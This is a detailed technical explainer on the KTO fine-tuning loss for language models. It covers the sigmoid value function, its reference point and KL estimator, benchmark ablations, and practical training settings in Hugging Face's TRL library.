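No example is hard in this sense at the start of training. Even a desirable response to which the reference policy assigns a very low probability starts with a log-ratio of zero, which gives it the maximum weight. The weight depends on how far training has moved the policy from the reference on that response. A mislabelled example therefore affects the model as much as a correctly labelled one until other examples have pushed its log-ratio in the direction opposite to its label.

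### Testing the shape

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether the sigmoid's shape matters by replacing it and training again. They started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a language model already trained with supervised fine-tuning, and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of compared responses that they split into desirable and undesirable ones. The table shows scores on school maths problems (GSM8K), difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH), programming problems (HumanEval), questions in several languages (TydiQA) and open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval 2).

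| Value function | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before KTO) | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| Sigmoid, σ | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| Log-sigmoid, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| Linear | 42.0 | 6.1 | 28.8 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

Using $-\log\sigma$ as the loss lowered the score by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of a score is about 1.4 points, and the drop is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. HumanEval has only 164 problems and a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the small differences in that column are uninformative. Repeating the training could shift any of these scores further, and the table has only one score per variant.

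The only change the log-sigmoid makes to the gradient is that examples on the wrong side of the reference point keep their full influence. The drop on GSM8K and BBH is thus fairly direct evidence that reducing the influence of the hardest examples helped on this dataset. But on TydiQA, training with the sigmoid lowered the score by 5 points compared with the model before KTO, while training with the log-sigmoid didn't lower it.

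The linear function gives every example the same influence throughout training, as does the unweighted loss that Rafailov and colleagues tested. Their model ended up repeating two words. The linear variant of KTO did not break down as completely. It scored only 6.1 on BBH, but it beat both the log-sigmoid variant and the model before KTO on AlpacaEval 2.

A larger step size probably does not fully explain these failures. At the reference point, the weight is twice as large for the log-sigmoid as for the sigmoid, but Ethayarajh and colleagues trained with RMSProp, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of a constant factor.

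They also varied the weight of desirable responses while keeping $\lambda_U$ at 1.

| $\lambda_D$ | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The setting in the first row weights undesirable responses twice as much as desirable ones, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for human loss aversion. It has the worst BBH score in the table, 22 points below equal weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that loss aversion may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

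Changing β had smaller effects. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raised GSM8K from 53.5 to 54.0 and lowered BBH from 52.6 to 49.8. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered GSM8K to 45.0 and BBH to 51.8. The GSM8K drop could indicate underfitting, since the sigmoid saturates within a few nats at β = 0.5.

### Human-aware losses

KTO was part of a broader claim about why training on human feedback works. In their 2024 conference paper, *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues argued that DPO and similar methods already contain many of the biases that prospect theory describes. They called these methods "human-aware loss functions", or HALOs, and attributed part of their advantage over plain imitation to these biases.

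The definition starts from a score $s_\theta(x,y)$, which is the log-ratio multiplied by some positive factor. A loss is human-aware if, up to a constant, it is the average over the dataset of

$$a_{x,y}\;v\Big(s_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}\big[s_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

Here $Q$ is a distribution over responses that sets the reference point, $v$ is a value function that never decreases, and $a_{x,y}$ is a coefficient for each example. DPO fits this form if the example is the preferred response, $Q$ puts all its probability on the other response, $v$ is $\log\sigma$, and $a_{x,y}$ is −1. For KTO, $Q$ is the policy itself, so the expected log-ratio is the KL divergence.

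The 2024 definition also required $v$ to be concave for gains and allowed only +1 and −1 as coefficients. The revised paper drops the concavity requirement and allows any nonzero coefficient. Its new proof that PPO qualifies needs both changes. PPO multiplies the ratio of a token's new and old probabilities by the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the token was than expected. It stops rewarding increases in the ratio above a cap. The ratio equals $e^z$, where $z$ is the log-ratio, so it curves upward until it reaches the cap and isn't concave. The coefficient is minus the advantage, which can be any number.

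The proof also shows that requiring a reference point now restricts the definition very little. In the proof, $Q$ is a mixture of the policy and the reference policy for which the average log-ratio is zero. Such a mixture always exists because the average is at least zero under the policy and at most zero under the reference. In the earlier three-response example, where the averages are 0.040 and −0.047 nats, $Q$ would be 54% policy and 46% reference. The same construction would also let a version of KTO with $z_0$ fixed at zero meet the definition, although the paper still says that KTO needs its reference point to count as human-aware.

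This definition is so broad that belonging to the family is little evidence that a loss will work well. For example, the linear variant of KTO belongs to the family and scored 6.1 on BBH. The concavity requirement excluded value functions that become steeper as gains grow, which is the opposite of diminishing sensitivity. Without that requirement, the family's connection to human psychology is weaker than its name suggests.

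### Does the psychology justify the loss?

The log-ratio measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than a frozen reference model does. For prospect theory to justify KTO, people's satisfaction would have to follow this log-ratio roughly as it follows dollars. Experiments with gambles can't establish this, because Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw amounts of money, while a user who clicks a thumbs-down button sees a response and doesn't know its log-ratio. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

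They do offer a theoretical reason to care about human value as well as preferences. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict identical preferences, but a sigmoid value function turns them into different levels of satisfaction. This seems right, since a user can prefer one of two bad answers and still be unhappy with both. But the proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards change. If people's expectations rose by the same amount as the rewards, their satisfaction would stay the same.

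KTO uses only part of prospect theory. It keeps a reference point, makes diminishing sensitivity much stronger, sets loss aversion to zero by default and leaves out the distortion of probabilities. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add this distortion. They assume it has the same shape for text as for money, because measuring how people perceive the probabilities of so many possible texts would be intractable. They modify the losses to limit how far each token's probability ratio can move, and regularly replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. On instruction-following, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on a fixed dataset matched one trained online, while ordinary offline training performed much worse.

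The result is useful, but it is weak evidence for the psychology behind the method. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which one could try without knowing about prospect theory. The approach also worked for mathematical reasoning, where Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh acknowledge that human utility seems irrelevant. They suggest it may still matter because the reasoning is written in human language, but they also say there is "no guarantee" that prospect theory extends to generative models.

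Other uses of KTO involve no human judgement. *Step-KTO* (2025) trains models to solve maths problems, and a program labels each solution by checking its final answer against the correct one. The loss function has the same sigmoid, reference point and weights, even though the labels don't represent gains or losses that a person experiences.

The loss also has a simpler statistical justification. $1-\sigma(\beta z)$ is a smoothed count of errors, close to 0 for a desirable response far above the reference point and close to 1 for one far below. With equal weights, the average KTO loss is therefore roughly the share of responses on the wrong side of $z_0$. A response 40 nats too low and one 80 nats too low each count as about one error. Under $-\log\sigma$, the second would add nearly twice as much loss as the first, so a few badly wrong examples could dominate training.

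## What does the KL divergence term do inside the loss?

The KL divergence term in KTO's loss is the reference point, the log-ratio at which the sigmoid separates gains from losses. The loss doesn't penalise the policy for having a large KL divergence. Other training methods do, and people often describe KTO in the same language, so the difference is easy to miss.

### Constraint, reference point or penalty

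The KL divergence has three different uses in this family of methods.

| Use | Where it appears | Effect on an update |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint behind DPO | In the RLHF objective, but not in the loss itself | Indirect, through β and the log-ratios |
| Reference point in KTO | Inside the sigmoid, subtracted from the log-ratio | Changes how strongly each example pulls on the policy |
| Explicit penalty | As a separate term in the loss or the reward | Pulls the policy back towards the reference |

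Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an explicit penalty in a reinforcement learning trainer. The trainer sums the log-ratio over the tokens of a response that the policy has just generated, and uses the sum to penalise movement away from the reference. This penalty would move the policy even if no response in the batch had a label, whereas KTO's KL term would have no effect because there would be no labelled example for it to weight.

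*ToolRec*, a 2026 paper on suggesting queries to users of phone assistants, trains with KTO and describes β as "the KL-divergence penalty", which confuses β's role in KTO with its role in RLHF. In the RLHF objective, β multiplies the KL divergence, but in KTO it scales the distance from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues add to the confusion by calling the reference point a "KL penalty" when they explain why it works.

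### Why the KL divergence is a natural reference point

The formula behind DPO gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\hat r^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\hat r^*(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of $\pi^*$, which is β times its log-ratio. DPO removes the unknown $Z(x)$ by subtracting the reward of a second response to the same prompt. Subtracting an average reward works too. If we average both sides over responses $y'$ drawn from $\pi^*$, the log-ratio becomes a KL divergence and the last term stays as it is:

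$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_x(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The subscript is a reminder that this is the divergence on the single prompt $x$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\mathrm{KL}_x(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right).$$

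For an optimal policy, the right-hand side is the input to KTO's sigmoid. It is positive exactly when the response is better than the policy's average response to that prompt.

In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, the best policy has an average reward of 0.742 and a KL divergence of 0.192 nats.

| Response | Reward | Log-ratio of $\pi^*$ | Log-ratio minus KL | Reward minus average |
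|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1 | 0.450 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| $y_2$ | 0 | −0.550 | −0.742 | −0.742 |
| $y_3$ | −1 | −1.550 | −1.742 | −1.742 |

This identity holds for the best policy and doesn't prove that minimising the KTO loss produces that policy. During training, the same algebra applies to the policy's own implicit reward, which is only as accurate as training has made it so far. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead justify the reference point by assuming that people judge a response relative to all possible responses.

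The identity also requires a separate KL value for each prompt, but the 2024 draft of the KTO paper used a single value for the whole dataset. Bakshi (2024) quotes the draft's argument in *Paper Math*. The reference point is the expected reward of the optimal policy over all prompts. To reduce this to a KL divergence, the draft assumed that the partition function $Z(x)$ has an expected value of zero. That can't be true, because $Z(x)$ is a sum of positive numbers. The argument needs the average of $\log Z(x)$ to be zero, and even then $\log Z(x)$ doesn't cancel for individual prompts.

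For example, in the earlier pair of questions, every response to the easy question has reward 2, every response to the hard one has reward −2, and the best policy equals the reference on both. If the two questions are equally common, the average of $\beta\log Z(x)$ is zero, as the draft's argument requires. The reward for a response to the easy question is 2 above the dataset average, but its log-ratio minus the KL divergence is zero. With a separate average for each prompt, the reward minus the average is also zero, so the identity holds.

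In this example, a user who marks every answer to the easy question desirable and every answer to the hard one undesirable is judging absolute quality, whereas the per-prompt reference point only compares a response with the policy's usual response to the same prompt. The derivation therefore fits KTO's labels well only if "desirable" roughly means "better than what the model would normally write here".

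The current KTO paper defines the reference point separately for each prompt, as does *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025). Other recent work, including *MR-Align* (2025) and *ToolRec*, still defines it over the whole dataset. Neither definition matches what the software computes.

### Estimating the reference point from a batch

Since offline training doesn't sample responses from the policy, Ethayarajh and colleagues use a cheaper substitute for the KL divergence. They take the examples in a microbatch, the group that a device processes at one time, and shift the responses by one place, so that each prompt is followed by the response to a different prompt. They then average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero:

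$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples in the microbatch, and $y_{m+1}$ means $y_1$. All $m$ examples share the result. The method needs at least two examples, since with only one there is no other prompt to pair the response with.

The mismatched pairs require an extra forward pass. The log-ratios of the correct pairs are already available, but Ethayarajh and colleagues consider them unrepresentative because people often choose those responses as particularly good or bad examples, whose log-ratios tend to be far above or below zero.

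Here is a batch of four from late in a training run, with β = 0.1 and both label weights equal to 1.

| $i$ | Label of $y_i$ | Log-ratio of $y_i$ after $x_i$ | Log-ratio of $y_{i+1}$ after $x_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | desirable | 30 | −4 |
| 2 | undesirable | −20 | 6 |
| 3 | desirable | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | undesirable | 25 | 18 |

The last column adds up to 40, so $\hat z_0$ is 10 nats. The loss then compares each log-ratio in the third column with 10.

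| $i$ | Log-ratio minus $\hat z_0$ | Loss | Weight | Weight if $z_0=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.119 | 0.0105 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | −30 | 0.047 | 0.0045 | 0.0105 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.550 | 0.0248 | 0.0214 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.818 | 0.0149 | 0.0070 |

The third response is desirable, and the policy makes it about 3,000 times as likely as the reference does, but it still counts as a loss because its log-ratio is below 10.

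A single pair can change the result considerably. If the log-ratio of $y_4$ after $x_3$ were −30 instead of 20, the average would be −2.5, $\hat z_0$ would be zero, and the weights in the last column would apply.

### What the estimate measures

Suppose that the responses we average over come from some distribution $q$. For any prompt, the expected log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

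If $q$ is the policy, the second term is zero and the average is the KL divergence we want. If $q$ is the reference policy, the first term is zero and the average is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so it is never positive. In the first three-response example, these averages were 0.040 and −0.047 nats. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that the source of the samples determines the direction of the KL divergence.

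With responses sampled from the reference policy, a large enough batch would therefore always give $\hat z_0=0$ after clamping, however far the policy had moved. KTO's mismatched responses are answers to other questions, not samples from either model for this prompt, so the average rises when training makes this kind of text more likely after any prompt and falls when training makes it less likely. For example, $\hat z_0$ would rise if the policy learned to start every answer with a friendly greeting, as many of the stored responses do. A change specific to one question, such as learning the correct distance to the Moon, might not raise it, even if the policy's answers to that question changed completely.

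Clamping also biases the estimate upward. Suppose the raw averages in two batches are −6 and 4. Their mean is −1, but after clamping they become 0 and 4, with a mean of 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this bias and accept it in return for lower variance. Hugging Face's *kto trainer*, the 2025 code for KTO, averages over all devices first and then clamps once, so it would use 0 if the −6 and the 4 came from two devices.

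Negative averages can also occur with correct sampling. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that averaging sampled log-ratios is unbiased but noisy, and sometimes gives a negative estimate even though KL divergence can't be negative. The formula in PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* avoids negative values, but it is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the right model, so applying it to mismatched responses wouldn't give a true KL estimate.

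Ethayarajh and colleagues also call their estimator biased. They defend it partly by analogy with people, who would also judge a response against those they had recently seen rather than everything the model might write. The analogy is a reasonable account of human judgement, but it supports a different reference point from the KL divergence in the definition.

The estimate can therefore be misread in training logs. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* logs it as "kl" and describes it as the average estimated divergence between the policy and the reference model. A value of zero might mean that the policy has barely changed, or that it has changed a lot and now gives the stored responses lower probabilities.

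### Other versions of the estimate

Software and papers have computed the reference point in several other ways. Early code in Hugging Face's library, which Bakshi reproduces, compared desirable responses with the average log-ratio of the undesirable ones in the batch, and undesirable responses with the average of the desirable ones, rather than using mismatched pairs. It clamped both averages at zero. In the batch of four, these reference points would be 2.5 and 19 nats. As training separated the two groups, this version would move both towards the flat parts of the sigmoid sooner than a shared reference point would. We therefore can't infer exactly how the current loss behaves from results obtained with the early code.

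The instructions for a copy of the official code, *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, contain a teaching example that compares each response with the average for its own label. This would put the desirable reference point at 19 nats and the undesirable one at 2.5, the reverse of the early library code. The instructions include a warning that this is not the real KTO, but anyone who copied the example would get a loss that scores desirable responses relative to one another.

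*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) writes KTO's estimator as an average over all the other responses in the batch, each placed after the same prompt. That would give every prompt its own value, as the derivation requires, although the responses would still come from the wrong distribution. It would also take more computation, since a batch of four would need 12 mismatched pairs instead of 4, and a batch of 32 would need 992.

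*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes a variant for unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget certain material. The variant replaces the mismatched responses with the fixed sentence "I don't know", and its reference point measures how much more likely that sentence has become after the relevant prompts. This quantity appears in the formula as a KL divergence, but it is the log-ratio of one chosen response. Recent work such as *SLIME* (2026) still usually describes standard KTO with the mismatched estimator.

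### A reference point without a gradient

The training software treats the reference point $\hat z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this for stability, and write that the reference point "exists purely to control the loss saturation". An example's weight is positive at any distance from the reference point, so changing $\hat z_0$ can change the size of the example's gradient but can't reverse its direction. If a dataset contained only desirable responses, each example's gradient would still favor raising the probability of its response, no matter how large $\hat z_0$ became.

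Raising the reference point shifts weight towards responses with high log-ratios. In the batch of four, raising it from 0 to 10 nats more than doubles the weights of the responses at 30 and 25 nats and cuts the weight of the one at −20 by more than half. Because the examples share parameters, this can change the direction of the combined update, even though each example's gradient keeps its direction.

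Small errors in the estimate $\hat z_0$ have little effect on the weights. The logarithm of a weight changes by at most β for each nat that $\hat z_0$ changes, so at β = 0.1 an error of one nat changes any weight by at most 10.5%. An error of 10 nats can change a weight by a factor of up to 2.7 at β = 0.1 and nearly 150 at β = 0.5.

If the gradient flowed through $\hat z_0$, it would train the policy on the mismatched pairs, for example by changing the probability of an egg recipe after a question about the Moon. Whether that probability rose or fell would depend on which label had more total weight in the batch. The update also wouldn't follow the gradient of the true KL divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that differentiating a KL estimate is generally incorrect even in reinforcement learning, where the samples do come from the policy.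 Changing the policy also changes which responses it produces, and differentiating the log-ratios of a fixed sample leaves this out.

### Does the reference point prevent blunt changes?

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer an intuition for why KTO works. If the model increases the log-ratio of a desirable response "in a blunt manner", the KL divergence rises too, and the loss doesn't improve. This forces the model to learn exactly what makes the response desirable. The 2024 draft made the same argument but used the phrase "in a generic way" instead.

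Suppose a blunt change, such as a general preference for numbered lists, adds 5 nats to every log-ratio in the batch of four, for both correct and mismatched pairs. Then $\hat z_0$ rises from 10 to 15, and every difference from the reference point stays the same, as does every loss. So the first half of the intuition is right. It holds better with the mismatched estimate than with a true KL divergence, because mismatched pairs respond mainly to changes that don't depend on the prompt.

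But nothing prevents the model from making the blunt change of raising every log-ratio, because the gradient does not include the resulting rise in $\hat z_0$. In this batch, the desirable examples push the log-ratios up with a total weight of 0.0353, and the undesirable ones push them down with 0.0194. The difference of 0.0158 favours raising every log-ratio, although doing so would leave the loss unchanged. A gradient through $\hat z_0$ would cancel this upward push and make the intuition literally true, but that gradient is stopped.

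The reference point keeps the labels useful when every log-ratio shifts by the same amount. If every log-ratio in the batch rose by 50 nats and $z_0$ were fixed at zero, the undesirable response in the fourth example would have a log-ratio of 75 and a weight of 0.00006, so training would almost stop correcting it. With the estimated reference point, which would rise to 60, its weight would still be 0.0149, and the policy could keep learning the difference between good and bad responses. However, the push that raised all the log-ratios would also continue at the same strength, unless the upward push from desirable labels and the downward push from undesirable labels balanced each other.

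Clamping weakens the argument when all log-ratios decrease together. If every log-ratio fell by 20 nats, the raw average would be −10 and $\hat z_0$ would be zero. The loss for the undesirable response in the fourth example would drop from 0.818 to 0.622, even though the policy had learned nothing specific to that response. Higher losses on the desirable responses would offset this drop in a balanced batch, but if most labels were undesirable, the policy could substantially lower the loss by making all the stored text less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that a nonnegative KL term allows faster saturation for losses.

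### What happens without it

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained a version of KTO with $z_0$ fixed at zero, using the same starting model and data as in their tests of the sigmoid's shape. The last row of the table shows standard KTO trained on only one of the two responses to each prompt, which halves the data.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
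| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO with $z_0=0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with half the data | 50.0 | 49.9 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

Removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points and the BBH score by 3.6, slightly more than removing half the data did. Every GSM8K score in this experiment is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test on 200 questions instead of the full 1,319. The standard error of the difference would then be about 5 points, so the 4.0-point drop could easily be due to chance. Each version was also trained only once. All five scores fell, which hints at a real effect, but the drops on HumanEval and AlpacaEval 2 are tiny.

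Removing the KL term has a modest effect compared with switching to the log-sigmoid, which lowered scores by more than twice as many points on both GSM8K and BBH. DPO scored 40.0 on GSM8K and 44.1 on BBH in this experiment, so KTO without the KL term kept more than half of its lead over DPO.

The derivation helps explain why fixing $z_0$ at zero works fairly well. At the optimum, a response has a positive log-ratio when its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$. This threshold equals the best policy's average reward minus β times the KL divergence, so it never exceeds that average. It is also never below the reference policy's average reward. In the three-response example with β = 1, the reference policy's average is 0.3, the threshold is 0.55, and the best policy's average is 0.742. Fixing $z_0$ at zero therefore still tests whether a response is good for its prompt, but by a lower standard.

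The experiment compares the mismatched estimate with zero, not with a KL divergence computed from the policy's own samples. It is weak evidence that a moving reference point helps, and we can't tell from it whether any benefit comes from approximating the KL divergence. Another quantity that followed the typical log-ratio might work equally well. Jung and colleagues' BCO, for example, uses the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of the two labels.

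Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend $z_0=0$ in one situation, when the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same responses that KTO uses as desirable examples. They expect the policy to have little left to learn from those responses. It would mainly take probability away from undesirable responses and spread it over others, which changes the KL divergence very little. A simple calculation supports this. If a policy stops producing a set of responses that had total probability $p$ under the reference, and scales up everything else equally, its KL divergence is $-\log(1-p)$. That is 0.11 nats for $p=0.1$ and only 0.69 nats for $p=0.5$. At β = 0.1, a reference point this small barely affects the weights, so omitting it saves the extra forward pass with little effect on training.

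The KTO paper treats the KL estimate as necessary when there was no supervised fine-tuning, or when the fine-tuning used responses outside the KTO data. The paper's experiment covers the second case, because its starting model was fine-tuned on a different dataset, UltraChat. The result weakly supports keeping the estimate in that case, but doesn't test the paper's advice to drop it after fine-tuning on the same responses.

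## How is a model trained with this loss in practice?

A KTO training run needs a starting model, a file of labelled responses and a handful of settings. The trainer in Hugging Face's library TRL reads records with three fields:

```
{"prompt": "Why does the Moon have phases?",
 "completion": "As the Moon goes round the Earth, we see more or less of its sunlit half.",
 "label": true}
```

The library calls the response a "completion", and its label is true if the response is desirable and false if it is undesirable. Hugging Face advises including at least one example of each label, but mentions that some users have trained successfully on only one. With only desirable responses, KTO serves much the same purpose as SFT. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this, KTO averaged 31.1 over six benchmarks at β = 0.1 and 29.6 at β = 0.01, compared with 29.7 for SFT.

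### Turning other judgements into labels

Many public datasets contain pairs of responses, which TRL splits automatically, labelling the preferred response true and the other false. According to Hugging Face's *Data Utilities*, the split copies any extra columns to both new records, so a column with the preferred response's score would also appear in the other response's record.

Splitting each preference pair into a desirable and an undesirable example assumes that every winner is good and every loser is bad. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* warns that both responses in a pair can be good or both bad, and recommends checking each one's absolute rating first, for example with a reward model. Suppose a judge has scored three pairs on a scale from 1 to 10, and we call scores above 5 desirable.

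| Scores | Labels from splitting | Labels from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | desirable, undesirable | both desirable |
| 8 and 3 | desirable, undesirable | desirable, undesirable |
| 3 and 2 | desirable, undesirable | both undesirable |

Splitting the pairs trains the model away from a response that scored 8 and towards one that scored 3. The threshold avoids this but discards the ranking within two of the pairs. It also gives scores of 5 and 6 opposite labels, and scores of 6 and 10 the same label. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving extreme scores more weight, which recovers some of the lost information.

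Labels for individual steps of a solution must be merged into one label for the whole response. In Hugging Face's example, a response is desirable only if every step is correct. A solution with nine correct steps and one mistake is therefore labeled undesirable, and KTO lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the mistake.

Other conversions rely on stronger assumptions. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) labels doctors' original replies as undesirable and more soothing versions as desirable. The originals may be medically sound, so "undesirable" means little more than "less comforting". In the post that launched the method, *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh suggests labelling customer conversations by whether they led to a sale. But a sale also depends on the customer's budget, and a misleading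 response can produce one.

### One training step

Each step processes a small batch of records:

```
for x, y, label in batches:            # at least 2 records each
    y_shifted = y moved along by one place

    ratio = logp(policy, x, y) - logp(reference, x, y)

    without gradients:
        mismatch = logp(policy, x, y_shifted) - logp(reference, x, y_shifted)
        z0 = max(0, mean(mismatch))

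    s = sigmoid(beta * (ratio - z0))
    loss = mean(lambda_D * (1 - s) if label else lambda_U * s)

    compute the gradient of the loss and update the policy
```

The function `logp` runs a model over the prompt and response and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Each training step calls it four times, because both models process the correct pairs and the mismatched pairs that estimate the reference point. Only the policy's pass over the correct pairs needs a gradient. If computing a gradient takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, KTO needs about 50% more computation per response than DPO, which has no mismatched pairs. Even so, Hugging Face used KTO to train a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters on about 14,000 records in roughly 30 minutes with eight H100 GPUs.

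TRL creates the mismatched pairs before training starts, so it has to read the records in a fixed order. Developers should therefore split any pairs and then shuffle the dataset beforehand. If all the desirable records came first, the model would train on them for a long time before reaching any undesirable ones. If the two halves of a split pair were next to each other, the shift could place a response after its own prompt, leaving that pair matched.

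The trainer does not run with a microbatch of one record. Shifting the responses would leave the only response paired with its own prompt, so its log-ratio would become the reference point whenever it was positive. A desirable response would then keep the maximum weight no matter how high its log-ratio rose.

Hugging Face recommends at least 4 records per microbatch and 16 to 128 records per update (the effective batch size). TRL's default of 8 records per device gives an effective batch size of 8 on one GPU, which is below this range, and 64 on eight GPUs. Developers with one GPU can reach the range by adding up the gradients of several microbatches before each update. This makes the update less noisy but doesn't improve the estimate of the reference point, which still comes from a single microbatch.

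By default, TRL cuts off each example after 1,024 tokens, counting the prompt. A long maths solution whose only error is in the last line would lose that error but keep its undesirable label.

### Learning rate and β

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Published recommendations and settings for it differ by a factor of 100. The lowest value in the table comes from *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on reasoning problems.

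| Source | Learning rate | β |
|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, revised paper | start at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |
| Hugging Face, advice for most models | at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |
| Hugging Face, default | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 |

Hugging Face also gives a general learning rate range of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. It advises against going outside this range even when the dataset is small, and recommends more passes over the data instead. The starting value in the KTO paper is at the top of the range. A cautious approach is to begin at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and try 5 × 10⁻⁶ if the implicit rewards barely change.

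Response length may explain part of the gap between these learning rates and the much lower one. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens of context. Because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, making every token 0.1% more likely raises it by 0.2 nats for a 200-token response and by 5 nats for a 5,000-token one. At β = 0.5, an example's weight halves when its log-ratio is 3.5 nats from the reference point. A learning rate that suits short chat responses could therefore push long solutions into the flat parts of the sigmoid within a few updates. Lee and colleagues used the same learning rate for DPO, so the low value probably reflects their model and data more than anything specific to KTO.

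β and the learning rate also interact. Hugging Face advises lowering the learning rate when β is lower. This may seem odd, since β multiplies the gradient and a lower β already makes it smaller. But TRL's default optimizer, AdamW, rescales each update and so cancels most of that effect, as RMSProp does. What remains is the later saturation. At β = 0.01, examples keep their influence ten times as far from the reference point as at β = 0.1, so the policy can drift much further before the loss slows it down.

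### Unequal numbers of labels

Users may click thumbs-down far more often than thumbs-up, or the reverse. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for this. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, the quantity to control is the weighted ratio

$$\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}.$$

The revised KTO paper recommends a ratio $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 3/2, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. TRL recommends a ratio between 1 and 4/3. With 1,000 desirable examples, 10,000 undesirable examples and $\lambda_U=1$, the ratio is $\lambda_D/10$, so the paper's range for $\lambda_D$ is 10 to 15 and TRL's is 10 to 13.3.

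TRL's range matches the one in the 2024 version of the paper, and Hugging Face's code cites the paper as its source. The worked example in that version gives the upper limit as 10.33, apparently a mistake for 13.33, the value Ethayarajh and colleagues used in an experiment where they discarded 90% of the desirable examples. The exact limit probably doesn't matter much. In their tests, a ratio of 4:3 worked best on a mixture of three datasets, whichever label was in the minority, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. A ratio below 1 adds loss aversion, which may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

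Developers should adjust only one of the two weights. In the example above, setting $\lambda_D=10$ or $\lambda_U=0.1$ would balance the labels, but setting both would give the desirable examples ten times the total weight of the undesirable ones.

Weighting makes each of the 1,000 desirable examples count ten times, along with any mistake in its label, but it adds no information about what a good response looks like. Updates also become more uneven, because a random microbatch of eight records has a 47% chance of containing no desirable example. With an effective batch of 64, the chance is about 0.2%, which is a good reason to use larger batches when one label is rare.

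### The starting model, adapters and memory

The usual recipe is SFT followed by KTO, as in RLHF. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that larger Llama models, with 13 and 30 billion parameters, did about as well with KTO alone as with both stages, as judged by GPT-4. None of the other methods they tested did as well without SFT as with it. Without SFT, DPO produced much longer responses, in which the model rambled and invented whole conversations, while KTO kept the average length about the same. Smaller or weaker models may still need SFT, but developers who start from a published chat model are using one that has already been fine-tuned.

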